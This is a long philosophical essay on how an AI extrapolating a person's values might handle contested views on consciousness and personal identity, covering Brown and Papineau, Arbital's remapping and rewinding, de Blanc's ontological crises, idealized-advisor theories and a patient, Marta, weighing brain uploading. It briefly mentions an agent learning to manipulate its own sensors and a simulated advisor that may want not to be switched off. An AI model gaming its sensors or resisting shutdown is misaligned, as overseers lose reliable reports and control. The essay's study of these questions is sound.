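A question is open if its answers describe different possibilities and nobody knows which is true. The dispute between dualists and physicalists seems open in this sense. Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, show that the two sides can state it without the word "conscious", by asking whether a perfect physical duplicate of a person would have to be a duplicate in every respect. Neither side has made an error that an AI could point to, so there is nothing to repair. The AI has to act without an answer or leave the question to someone else.

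Philosophers also disagree about the diagnosis. An illusionist would tell Alfred that he believes in something that doesn't exist, and a dualist would tell him that his question is real and still open. Someone who reduces consciousness to its functions would tell him that he and his neighbour are arguing about a word. A designer who chooses a repair also chooses one of these diagnoses, and that choice can be as contested as Alfred's original view.

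### Elimination or reduction

Brown and Papineau ask whether consciousness is like caloric or like the stars. Scientists once believed in caloric, a fluid that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones, and they concluded that there was no caloric when they found that no such fluid existed. Astronomers once believed that celestial spheres carried the stars around the earth, but they still believed in the stars after finding that there were no spheres.

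There are three main positions here, and similar ones on persons and free will. Anti-reductionists think the thing exists and is something beyond its physical parts. Reductionists think it exists and consists of more basic things. Nihilists think nothing in the world fits the description, so it doesn't exist. On persons, anti-reductionists believe in souls or some further fact. Parfit is a reductionist, who thinks a person's existence consists in a body and a series of thoughts and experiences, much as a nation's existence consists in people living together on some territory. He quotes Buddhist texts for the nihilist position that there are thoughts and actions but no person who thinks or acts. Parfit would say that there were no witches, only persecuted women, but he would not say the same of nations or people.

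Anti-reductionists disagree with the other two camps about what the world contains. Brown and Papineau argue that reductionists and nihilists about consciousness disagree only about what the word "conscious" means. Both camps think everything concrete is physical. The nihilists, here the illusionists, think "conscious" means something no physical state could be, so nothing is conscious. The reductionists think people merely had a false belief about conscious states, as they did about stars.

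According to Brown and Papineau, nothing settles which side is right about the meaning. A word needs some description, because someone who points at a shoe and says "that" could mean this shoe, this type of shoe or the leather. But once the description picks out one thing, speakers have no reason to decide which of their other beliefs about it are part of the word's meaning. Scientists don't worry about whether "atom" means something with a nucleus, because all atoms have one. Similarly, when most people were confident that conscious states were non-physical, they didn't need to decide whether the word required it. People who now think everything is physical do have to decide, and earlier usage allows either choice.

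An obvious objection is that some of these choices seem forced. If the people of Salem had learned that the women on trial had no magical powers, they would surely have stopped calling them witches. Brown and Papineau accept that people would have had strong practical reasons to stop, but deny that such reasons show what the word already meant. Others might object that people can hardly resist thinking of consciousness as non-physical. Brown and Papineau reply that people also found it very natural to think that celestial spheres carried the stars around the earth, but this didn't settle whether the word "star" required such spheres. *The Futility of Reduction* questions whether reductionism is a separate position. Astronomers could discover that the morning star is the evening star, or that the supposed planet Vulcan doesn't exist, but nobody could discover that Vulcan reduces to Mars. It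 concludes that the real choice is between identifying a thing with something else and eliminating it. Brown and Papineau can agree, since their reductionists identify conscious states with physical ones.

This choice of words could change how an AI acts. Suppose two AIs have the same physics and neuroscience, and each has to extrapolate someone's wish that fewer animals suffer. One says that suffering doesn't exist and deletes the wish. The other says that suffering consists of certain brain activity and goes on protecting animals. If Brown and Papineau are right, the first AI hasn't discovered anything the second missed, so "suffering doesn't exist" would be a poor reason to ignore the wish.

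### Remapping and the example of heat

Brown and Papineau leave the choice between eliminating and reducing to practical considerations. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that when a value is at stake, the default should be to keep it. In its example, people value warmth for its own sake. They want the world itself to be warm, just as they want their friends to be happy and not merely seem so. Then scientists find that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Imagining the particles moving, however fast, doesn't give people any feeling of warmth. They might conclude that the universe has always been cold, or they might remap the value by concluding that warmth has been moving particles all along, and go on preferring summer to winter.

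The argument for remapping starts with people's emotions, which respond to a built-in picture of the world in which warmth is a basic property. Nobody had any reason to expect physics to match that picture. Someone who gives "there is really no such thing as heat" as a reason to stop caring about warmth is recommending that people value only what is basic in physics. No experiment supports that recommendation, even if the statement sounds like a discovery. Arbital suggests asking what people would have valued if they had grown up knowing the physics and nobody had told them to be upset about it. They would probably have liked warm summers and thought of them as full of fast particles.

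Arbital applies the same reasoning to happiness, moral responsibility and even preferences. *Secrets of the eliminati* describes a dispute over whether people have goals. Reductionists look for goals in the neurons, while eliminativists think goals appear only in a high-level description of what people do. Arbital would remap here too. Experiments show that people have inconsistent preferences, but an AI can still try to work out reasonably coherent ones from them, which seems better than deciding that nobody wants anything.

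Heat is an easy case, as Arbital acknowledges, because people can see how moving particles would melt ice. The gap between mind and brain is larger. When physicists identified heat with motion, they could treat the feeling of warmth as something in the person and not in the fire. Nobody can do this with consciousness, because the feeling is what needs explaining. *Heat vs. Motion* partly answers this worry by pointing out that two very different ideas can refer to the same thing, and that nobody can find out whether they do just by examining the ideas. So if someone pictures neurons firing and sees no pain there, this doesn't show whether pain is neurons firing or something else.

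Remapping a value also requires a single thing to map it to, and sometimes there are several. Arbital's example is people who valued the heat of a fire and the heat of chilli peppers as "warmth", and then learned that the two are physically different. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong makes a similar point about temperature. Physicists now define it by how energy changes with entropy, but the study of how people feel hot and cold also developed from the old idea of temperature.

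Armstrong has tried this with image classifiers. In the training pictures, smiling faces always come with the word "happy" and other faces with the word "sad", so a classifier could sort them by either the faces or the words. When it is later shown a smiling face with the word "sad", it should detect that its training fits two rules and offer both. Alfred's experience with animals has been like those training pictures. Every animal he had met was living tissue and also had the organization of a brain, until the aliens built one with only the organization. If Alfred remaps, he keeps valuing whatever an animal's happiness consists of. But remapping doesn't settle whether that is the tissue or the organization, so he and his neighbour could both remap and still disagree about Doggo.

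### Rewinding past a false theory

Sometimes people build a false theory on top of a feeling. Suppose the people who loved warmth had also believed in a fluid called caloric, and had decided that caloric was what made warmth good. After scientists gave up caloric, it would be more sensible to rewind than to remap. Rewinding means setting the theory aside, returning to the original feeling about warmth, and attaching that feeling to the motion of particles. Someone who remapped might instead look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity, and start valuing that.

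Arbital's real-world example is someone who believes that goodness is whatever God commands and then stops believing in God. They could despair over the loss. They could obey the nearest thing to a God they can find. Or they could rewind to the feelings about kindness and fairness that they had before they used God's commands to explain them, and work out what those feelings imply in a world without God. Arbital expects most people in this position to find rewinding the most attractive.

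Rewinding works only if there is an earlier state to return to. Arbital gives the example of aliens born with a sense that whatever their Hive Queen commands is right, who later begin to suspect that she doesn't know everything. They can't go back to a time before they trusted her. They could instead remap, either by deciding that a queen who knows a great deal is good enough or by trying to build one who knows more.

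It is hard to say whether beliefs about personal identity are like caloric or like the aliens' trust in their queen. Someone who was taught in childhood that a soul carries them from one day to the next could give up that theory. But Parfit thinks that even people who don't believe in souls tend to assume that, if someone wakes up in pain tomorrow, they themselves either will or won't feel that pain. If this assumption is part of how people naturally think about themselves, an AI can't rewind past it and has to either find the best remapping or conclude that this part of the person's concern doesn't refer to anything.

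### Why consistency cannot choose

An AI can't pick the right repair just by looking for the most consistent set of values. Arbital explains why with the example of someone who has just learned what heat is and doesn't know how to feel about it. This state is unstable, and the person wants to resolve it. They could lose all their feelings about warmth, and would then neither value it nor wish that they did. Or they could come to feel about moving particles as they once felt about warmth, and would then want to go on feeling that way. Both outcomes are consistent, and a person who reached either would have no reason to switch to the other. Wanting to be consistent therefore gives the confused person a reason to settle on one of them, but no reason to choose one over the other.

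So the case for remapping has to appeal to people who are still confused. They have to judge whether it really seems sensible to end up valuing nothing because the world consists of parts. Arbital admits that this looks circular, because "sensible" and "should" are among the ideas that may need remapping. It replies that people who remap these ideas will still approve of having done so. That is true, but people who dropped them would have no regrets either, so the argument depends on how convincing it is to someone who has done neither.

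Arbital suggests it may be lucky that people can't rewrite their own minds. Someone who decides that warmth is worthless still has the old feelings, and can change their mind when the theory starts to look foolish. An AI that models a person after a million years of thought may remove this protection. If the modelled person can edit their own feelings, they might drop a value early on and have nothing left that could bring it back.

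### Which explicit theories to keep

Rewinding past every theory would remove people's explicit principles, which are much of what they care about. Arbital gives the example of Alice, who believes in private property. She has natural feelings about ownership and about deserving a reward for effort, and her parents taught her true facts about the economies of East and West Germany. Then she realizes that property consists of atoms and that she exchanges some of her own atoms with the air at every breath. She could give up the idea of ownership, start again from her feelings about it, or keep her theory and accept that the atoms she owns change over time. Her theory didn't come from a factual mistake, so she has no obvious reason to rewind.

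Arbital sets out three possible rules for an AI. It could keep people's explicit moral theories unless doing so takes an enormous stretch, distrust theories that people reached by fragile reasoning, or keep only the feelings. One argument for keeping theories is that a person's values should look mostly familiar after the repair, except where the AI has corrected a definite error. Another is that a person would hardly feel helped by an AI that discarded a principle she cherished when it contained no factual error. The main argument against keeping theories is that people are very bad at constructing them. Many moral theories are incoherent or evil, and people often adopt them because they seem to support a group they favour. An AI that preserved them all might find no coherent result.

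The hardest case for rewinding is a good principle that grew out of a false belief. Babies are not born thinking that all sapient beings should have rights. According to Arbital, Christian theology, including the belief that God created all human souls equal and loves them equally, historically helped cause explicit opposition to slavery. If there are no souls and no God, an AI that rewound past every theory with a false premise in its history might discard the principle that slavery is wrong, and might not recover it from the feelings that remained.

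This is a strong argument against rewinding based on history, but a weaker one against rewinding based on what a person's values depend on now. Most people who oppose slavery today would presumably still oppose it if they stopped believing in souls, because they could appeal to enslaved people's suffering and wishes. The dependence test would show this, and an AI could then correct the belief and leave the principle alone. Some people's opposition might depend on the belief, and for them the danger remains. Theology is also a mixed example, because defenders of slavery quoted the Bible too, and a rule that preserved theological principles in general would have preserved theirs.

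Armstrong's example of "all men are created equal" also supports keeping explicit principles. The men who signed that statement did not have women in mind, but he thinks it led fairly directly to votes for women. People made that progress by taking the principle more seriously than the signers had, and they could not have made it by going back to the signers' feelings.

Arbital's last argument is that nobody can choose the rule in advance. Extrapolating only from feelings might produce people who are selfish and rather angry, while preserving theories might produce a mass of claims about who is going to Hell. Arbital suggests letting one person look at the result and reject it if it is horrifying, but objects that an ancient Greek might have been horrified to learn how little later people would value a glorious death in battle.

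### Translating a goal between two models

So far a person's own judgment has guided the repairs, but an AI that changes its model of the world may need a procedure it can run by itself. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so it can no longer use the goal to judge which outcomes are good. This is an ontological crisis, and the agent can't plan until it resolves the crisis.

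De Blanc tries to resolve the crisis by translating the agent's goal from the old model to the new one. Defining the goal by what the agent's sensors report would avoid the crisis, because the possible reports stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this option because people who build an agent want it to change the world, and an agent whose goal depends only on sensor reports may learn to manipulate its sensors.

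In de Blanc's models, the world is in one of a finite number of states. Each action moves it from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain observations. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to a mixture of several. If U gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)), the average value of the old states that s maps to.

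To find a good map, de Blanc also needs a second map ψ, which goes from the old model to the new one. With both, the agent can use either model to imitate the other. It can take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. The better the maps, the closer this comes to what the new model predicts directly. Write T₀ and T₁ for the effects of an action in the old and new models, A₀ and A₁ for the observations that each state produces, and D for a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. The agent chooses φ and ψ to make this total as small as possible, with the terms in T added up over all the actions:

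D(T₁, ψT₀φ) + D(T₀, φT₁ψ) + D(A₁, A₀φ) + D(A₀, A₁ψ)

De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a four-cell corridor and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, but can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the map his program found. The last column adds a different goal, standing in the second cell of the old corridor.

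| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the old second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end of the old corridor becomes the right end of the new one, as most people would expect. The goal of standing in the second cell is harder to translate. The new middle cell has no counterpart in the old corridor, so it gets half the value, although nobody decided that it was half as good.

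De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It works only for models with a limited number of states and for agents whose sensors and actions stay the same, and it would take too much computation for large models. Even for the corridor, the program produced different maps from different starting points, and he reports the best of ten runs.

Contested philosophical views raise a further problem, because they often make no difference to what anyone observes. In Alfred's model, Doggo is either switched off or running and happy. His neighbour's model is the same, except that Doggo feels nothing when running. The same actions lead from one state to the other in both models, and the states look the same from outside. De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the models' structure, not on the states' labels, so it would match the two running states perfectly. An AI that moved from Alfred's model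 to his neighbour's would value a Doggo without feelings as much as Alfred valued a happy one, and would buy the battery. Alfred might have told it that Doggo would be worth nothing to him without feelings. The method matches states by their role in each model, so it can't detect that a value depended on a mistake about something with no observable effects.

### Selfhood and pain

In 2012, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that people face ontological crises too. Imagine a robot that collects loose change around a house. Its model of the world contains coins, sofas and people, and its goal refers to coins. If someone replaces this model with particle physics, the robot can no longer find anything that its goal refers to, and it crashes. People's everyday model contains themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and treats all three as basic. It represents someone's pain as something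 like a label on that person. Being selfish is easy in this model, because it only requires treating the object labeled "me" differently from the rest. A model that contains only particles has no such labels, so an AI with that model would need a detailed description of which particles make up itself in order to be selfish.

People have put this problem off more than they have solved it. They keep their everyday model and use physics to improve its predictions in particular situations, such as bridge building. They have never had to say exactly which movements of particles are pain, or which pattern is a particular person. Putting it off may stop working if people can copy themselves, merge with one another or run on unfamiliar hardware. Someone who believes that everyone's wishes should count equally would then have to decide whether a thousand copies of one person get a thousand votes.

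Wei Dai doubted that a principled translation has to exist. Evolution built the everyday model from whatever worked, so its categories need not correspond to anything in physics. Many people also dislike arbitrary moral rules. If every translation turned out to be arbitrary, they might reject them all, and nihilism would then be a reasonable response rather than a passing mood. This challenges Arbital's assumption that there is usually a sensible way to carry a value over.

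One reply is that human values already apply to the physical world. The world causes a person to form a picture of it, and the person judges that picture good or bad, so physical states already map to value judgments, even though nobody has written the mapping down. But this mapping covers only worlds that a person could perceive and think about in the usual way, so it gives no way to judge a merged mind that no human brain has a picture of. It also repeats people's mistakes, since Alfred's picture of Doggo would be the same whether or not Doggo felt anything.

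The problem behind the worry about arbitrariness may be that "pain" and "me" have too many acceptable translations, rather than too few. People could choose among them by asking why they care about pain and about themselves. Someone who wants to survive in order to finish a book may not mind which theory of identity is true, as long as whoever results can finish it. Asking why helps less with pain, because most people don't care about pain for the sake of anything else.

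Armstrong sees no theoretical reason why extending human values to new situations must succeed or must fail. He points out that people have already extended concepts in physics and morality, mostly without disaster. He treats the question largely as a matter for experiment, and his image classifiers are a small start. Others would have the AI start with human concepts and change them only in ways that people would endorse on reflection, because a wish for more happiness makes sense whether or not happiness appears in physics. An AI that did this would not need a general method of translation, but it would need to know whose reflection counts and what those people know when they reflect.

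## Correcting the view as an idealized advisor would

Many moral philosophers would say that something is good for a person if an idealized advisor would want the person to have it. The advisor is the same person, but with knowledge of the relevant facts and no mistakes in reasoning. An AI could correct a contested view in the same way, by giving the advisor the true view and then asking for advice.

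These theories start from the fact that people often want things that do them no good. An article co-written by crazy88, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, describes someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water. People also fail to want things that would benefit them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) supposes that he has no desire to taste pineapple but would love it if he did. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick had already suggested looking to what people would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like.

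### What Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Smith idealize

Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly pictures the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time, and sees whether the desire survives. Someone who wants to be a surgeon to impress a parent who died years ago might find that the wish fades. Brandt counts any desire that survives as rational, whatever it is a desire for.

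Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) opposes the common view that morality is merely subjective or conventional, and also explains a person's good in terms of facts. According to Metapsychology's review of his collected essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton idealizes the whole person. He imagines a version of any person A, called A+, who knows everything about A and A's circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want.

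Railton asks what A+ would want for A, rather than what A+ would want for itself, because A+ has different needs. If A wants to see a film, it is good for A to look up when it starts. As crazy88 points out, A+ already knows the time and has no desire to look it up. If A copied the wishes A+ has for itself, A would miss the film. A+ also doesn't have to exist, because on Railton's account the actual A's dispositions to respond to information determine what A+ would want.

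Michael Smith reached a similar theory by trying to solve a puzzle, which he sets out in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). Moral judgments seem to express beliefs and to motivate people, but motivation seems to require desire. If judging an act right means believing that, under ideal conditions, one would want oneself to do it, then the judgment can be a belief and still be closely connected to desire. Smith's ideal agent is fully informed and perfectly rational. He expects such agents to agree in the end, whereas Railton's account allows different things to be good for different people.

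Lewis (2009), in a reprint of his part of *Dispositional theories of value*, holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He lists what this leaves open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. According to Sobel, Lewis requires only that people imagine the options with complete accuracy, not that they know every truth.

### Marta's advisor

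Suppose Marta has a fatal illness, and a clinic offers to scan her brain, which would destroy it, and run a digital emulation of her. She refuses for the same reason, and with the same numbers, as the person in model A of the earlier uploading example. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that the emulation would be her, and she values surviving that way at 100 and her remaining months at 40. Her AI now works out what an idealized version of her, Marta+, would advise.

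The AI first corrects ordinary factual errors. Marta thinks that emulations lose ten years of memories, but they lose about a week. The AI then has Marta+ imagine the options fully, including the scan, an emulation's conversations with Marta's daughter, and the last months in a hospice. It also corrects errors in her reasoning. Marta read three newspaper reports of a failed scan and counted three failures, but all three described the same one. Few people would object to these steps, but they don't address her reason for refusing, which is that she thinks the emulation would probably be someone else.

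To correct that belief, the AI has to give Marta+ a theory of personal identity. Uploading is worth 100 multiplied by the chance that the emulation is Marta, so the advice changes when that chance passes 0.4.

| What Marta+ believes | Chance that the emulation is Marta | Value of uploading | Advice, if staying is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biological view is true | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| What Marta believes now | 0.1 | 10 | Refuse |
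| The two views are equally likely | 0.5 | 50 | Accept |
| The psychological view is true, and covers emulations | 1 | 100 | Accept |

Finally, the AI asks Marta+ what she wants for Marta. Marta+ knows exactly how the illness will develop and has no use for a second medical opinion, but she would want Marta to get one before an irreversible scan. Railton's distinction also matters here because, if the AI runs Marta+ as a detailed simulation, she is already a digital mind and may want above all not to be switched off. Asking what she wants for Marta sets that wish aside, but her situation can still affect her opinion, since a simulation that remembers Marta's life is likely to feel that it is Marta.

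### The case for correction

Marta's wish to go on living is different from a wish to act on her own theory of what survival requires. If the psychological view is true and covers emulations, she is turning down what she values most because of a mistake. Suppose instead that the biological view is true and her brother, who holds the psychological view, accepts the same offer. He dies in the scanner with the help of an AI that kept his view. Both care about surviving, so each would fail by their own standard, not just the AI's.

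Sobel makes a similar point about desire in general. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. In one sense she wants this marriage, but in another she wants the marriage she falsely imagines. Sobel thinks people have this second sense in mind when they say that they didn't "really" want something.

In a comment on crazy88's article, Yudkowsky describes how an AI might make such corrections. It would model how the person decides, separate what the person values for its own sake from what the person believes, replace those beliefs with its own, and run the model again. If the AI knows that the glass contains bleach and that the person values water, it will bring water. Yudkowsky warns that an accurate model of a human would be very messy, and that replacing some of its beliefs and running it may not produce coherent advice. The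 method also does not distinguish what the AI knows from what it merely believes. This hardly matters in the bleach case, but an AI that happened to accept the psychological view would send Marta to the clinic.

### Enoch's challenge

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies the use of idealized desires in these theories instead of a person's actual ones. His target includes subjectivism about well-being, the view that a person's desires make things good for them rather than detect what is already good. Sobel summarizes the argument with the example of a watch. People replace a weak battery because it can make the watch wrong about the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, the reading could never be wrong, and people would no longer have this reason to replace the battery. Similarly, if Marta's desires make things good for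 her, it is unclear why anyone should improve them first. Enoch suspects that subjectivists idealize because actual desires give implausible answers, and that they are adjusting the theory to fit answers they accept on other grounds.

Sobel replies that the facts the advisor needs to get right are about what each option would be like, not about which option is good. He compares this to testing which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have the person rinse their mouth between samples and vary the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first flavour. The tester can do all this without any idea which flavour should win. Sobel adds that full information would be a poor way to rig the results, since it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

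Enoch also argued that subjectivists should favour actual desires by default, since subjectivists want a person's good to engage the person as they are. Railton had called a conception of someone's good "intolerably alienated" if that good might fail to engage them even when they were rational and aware. Sobel thinks informed desires meet this condition at least as well. When visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, the desires they form after hearing the answer don't seem threateningly alien to them.

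Enoch conceded that his argument does not rule out idealizing in a theory meant to reform our ordinary ideas about value rather than describe them. Sobel notes that Lewis, Brandt and Railton all meant their theories as reforms of this kind. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch rejected Sobel's defence of idealizing.

For contested philosophical views, Enoch's analogy partly supports correction. If there is a fact about whether the emulation would be Marta, then her belief about it is like a watch, and the AI has the ordinary reason to correct it. Enoch's challenge applies to improving desires that are supposed to create value, not to correcting beliefs about identity. But the AI has no equivalent of a second clock to check Marta's belief against. If the question is empty, there is also no correct answer for the AI to give her. Sobel's defence would then fail as well, because he accepts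 that an idealization loses its best justification when it can't be expected to give an accurate forecast.

### Whether one mind could do it

Sobel had earlier doubted that such a forecast is possible. He, David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb all criticized full-information theories on this ground in articles published between 1988 and 1995. Sobel's example is the first kiss. An advisor who had to know what every possible first kiss would be like could experience only one of them without having been kissed before.

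Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, explains why Rosati considers the problem more fundamental. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream seems easy, since tasting one doesn't change who the taster is. But a normal person would already have to be a certain sort of person to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, or a life of determined insensitivity. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that no stable character would be left to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown the idea of such an advisor to be puzzling but not impossible. He also suggests a more modest theory that requires only as much information as the person is capable of having, and thinks Rosati might accept it.

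The modest theory also reduces another of Rosati's worries, that people may not care what their advisors want. An advisor needs empathy to understand how a person's tactless remark hurts their friends, but the person may have no empathy. An imaginary self's obsession with chocolate gives someone who hates it no reason to order chocolate pie. Marta's advisor, having experienced centuries of digital life, might no longer feel the attachment to a body that makes Marta hesitate.

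crazy88 goes through four objections that Sobel made in 1994 and applies them to extrapolation by an AI.

- A person's advisors at different times may disagree, and it seems arbitrary to privilege one of them.
- An advisor who lives each life in turn, with amnesia in between, may be unable to judge those lives fairly once all the memories return.
- The same process might drive the advisor insane.
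- An advisor used to near-perfection might conclude that the actual person is so limited that they would be better off dead.

The last objection could apply to Marta even if no one changes her view of identity. If Marta+ came to value Marta's remaining months at 5 instead of 40, she would recommend the scan even at Marta's own odds of one in ten.

The article answers most of these objections by considering a parliament in place of the single advisor, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate several versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. No member would have to live every life, so amnesia would be unnecessary, but no member could compare all the lives, and the result might depend on who was appointed. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, most members of a randomly selected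 parliament could be mad. The article accepts these imperfections because an AI needs only a good enough estimate of what someone values, while a philosopher defining value needs a theory that is right in every case. This seems fair for many purposes, though in Marta's case the AI would have only one brain to scan.

Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, mentions another way to compare lives without an advisor who experiences them all. Some subjectivists measure how well a life goes by how far it satisfies the person's desires and how strong those desires are. But whether an emulation satisfies Marta's desire to survive depends on which theory of identity is true, so the AI still needs such a theory.

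### Galaxy Joe and the choice of procedure

Even a coherent advisor might be hard to trust. Carlsmith, who introduced the case of Alfred, argues that a person with full information would be more like a god than a well-read human. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who shows him an ideal world made of intricate patterns of light bouncing between microscopic machines that compute something he cannot understand. When he asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe says this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but his agreement wouldn't show whether that process gives people insight or ruins their values.

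His more ordinary example is a novel that turns altruists into egoists without making false statements or logical errors. An altruist who learns of its effect can see it as brainwashing or as a truer vision of life, and would certainly take the second view after reading it. One test for brainwashing is whether the same method could persuade people of any conclusion, as a sufficiently skilled orator could. But people would also grow attached to whichever town they were born in, and nobody thinks this makes the attachment fake. The test may also miss dangerous ideas that persuade through their content.

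The order in which people learn things may also affect what they conclude. Suppose one Marta+ spends a year among emulations who talk happily about their old bodies, another spends a year nursing the dying, and then both read the same arguments about identity. Each eventually has all the other's experiences, but they may interpret the arguments differently and never agree. Carlsmith thinks such differences could persist even with full information.

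A designer therefore has to choose which process has authority, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of choosing. Full information seems a natural requirement for everyone's process, but it doesn't settle how to weigh conflicting values or how much empathy and calm the advisor should have. If people choose their own process, some will choose one that locks in their present beliefs before they learn anything. If they choose it after idealization, the choice is circular, as with coherent extrapolated volition. Nearly any process can also produce people who approve of it, since people brainwashed into maximizing paperclips would be glad that it had happened.

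Idealizing in small steps may help. A person might trust a version of themselves who has had a good night's sleep and a month to think, and who might be better at choosing the next step. This avoids a leap to galaxy Joe, but a long series of small steps could still lead somewhere the person would have hated. Carlsmith also allows that different processes might agree on a good deal. For example, few plausible versions of him would devote their lives to eating bricks. Where the versions disagree, he treats them as possible advisors and thinks he has to decide for himself which to follow. In his view, making that choice partly creates his values rather than just discovering them. If he is right, Marta should be shown the advice from Marta+ and allowed to accept or reject it, at least while she can still be asked.

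### When full information does not settle the question

These problems would arise even if philosophers agreed about consciousness and identity. Contested views add another, which also came up with Alfred's blueprints. People who hold the biological or the psychological view can all accept everything Marta+ knows about the scan and the emulation, so the designer has to either include a theory of identity among the facts she is given or tell her how to weigh the arguments. Either way, her advice depends partly on the designer's own philosophical views.

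Sobel's perfect forecast can't fill the gap, because a forecast of what uploading would be like for Marta already assumes an answer to whether she would be there to experience it. The AI could give Marta+ a complete impression of the emulation's first morning, but the morning would seem like Marta's own whichever theory was true. In Alfred's case, an accurate impression of what it is like to be Doggo would have to include feelings or leave them out, which assumes an answer to whether Doggo has them.

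A designer who relies on expert opinion to stay neutral must still choose which survey question to use, and that choice can reverse the advice. The share of experts who support a view isn't really the probability that it is true, but suppose the designer treats it as one. If the designer takes the 44% support for the psychological view in the PhilPapers survey as the chance that the emulation would be Marta, uploading is worth 44 to her and she should accept. If the designer instead uses the same survey's 27% support for surviving as an emulation, uploading is worth 27 and she should refuse.

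Sobel's account of proper idealization shows why this is awkward for a subjectivist. He requires idealization to be procedural, meaning that it can't assume from the start that some goods are worthier of desire than others. He also rules out arbitrary procedures, such as favouring the desires someone has on Tuesdays or while wearing a hat, because these don't reveal what the person cares about. Supplying the psychological view seems to meet the first requirement, since that view doesn't imply that survival is good. But if the designer has no good evidence for the view, the advice Marta would give based on it is not much better than advice from an arbitrary procedure.

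The designer also cannot define the true theory as whichever one Marta+ would accept. If Marta+ then asked whether the emulation would be Marta, the answer would be whatever she was about to conclude. Carlsmith describes the same loop about value. A fully informed advisor may believe that the right act is whatever a fully informed person would do, but she still has to decide what to do.

### Whether a better reasoner would settle it

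One reply is that Marta+ would reason far better than any living philosopher. People's failure to agree is only weak evidence that a question has no answer, because they may not be clever enough to find it. Marta+ could also reasonably use methods that work in fields where people can check the results, such as physics and statistics. Carlsmith doubts that this is justified for values, where there may be no independent truth to find. It is easier to justify for the question of whether a silicon dog feels pain, because there may well be a truth about that.

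A designer would still need evidence that Marta+ had found the answer and had not just adopted one of the views. Agreement among advisors with very different starting points would be some evidence. The AI could begin with people who believe in souls, people who hold the biological view and people who hold the psychological view, and give each group the arguments in several different orders. If nearly all of them reached the same theory, the order in which they learned the arguments would be unlikely to explain their agreement. The AI might still have given them all the same bias, such as a strong preference for simple theories. To check for this, the designer would have to vary the standards by which they judge arguments as well as their opinions. If the advisors remained divided, that would suggest that full information and better reasoning, as the designer had defined them, do not settle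 the question.

The designer could also check whether the AI was merely persuasive by asking it to argue for the opposite theory with equal effort. If it could persuade people of either theory, their agreement would be weak evidence of which was true. Better evidence would be an argument that people who held the rejected view could follow in small steps and accept by their own standards, together with an explanation of why that view had seemed right to them.

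A record of success on other hard questions would give less reason to trust Marta+ about identity than it seems to. In mathematics a mistaken proof has a step that fails, and in physics a mistaken theory eventually makes a false prediction. If Marta+ is wrong about identity, nothing comparable will expose the mistake, because the emulation will wake up, remember signing the consent form and thank the clinic whether or not Marta has survived.

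## Letting beliefs and values adjust to each other in reflective equilibrium

Marta's advisor could not advise anything until someone supplied a theory of identity. An AI could instead start from everything Marta believes and values, find where these conflict, and adjust whatever can change with the least loss until nothing more needs adjusting. Philosophers call the resulting stable state reflective equilibrium, and often use the same name for the method.

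Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955, using logic as his example. People justify a rule of inference by showing that it yields inferences they accept, and justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules. They amend a rule if it yields an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium. He started from considered judgments, which people make calmly and confidently, without a stake in the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as allowing considered judgments "at all levels of generality", so they can be about abstract principles as well as particular cases.

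A narrow reflective equilibrium contains only a person's judgments and the principles that account for them. In 1979 Norman Daniels argued for a wide equilibrium, which must also fit background theories, such as theories of how societies work and what a person is. He wanted these theories to have some support apart from the moral judgments they are used to test, since otherwise they would just repeat those judgments.

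The AI starts with Marta's belief that an emulation would be someone else, along with her other views, and neither replaces the belief at the outset nor protects it from revision. The belief stays if giving it up would require bigger changes to her other views. If Marta also thinks that she is a living animal and that a teletransporter would kill her and build a copy, those views give her belief about emulations a lot of support.

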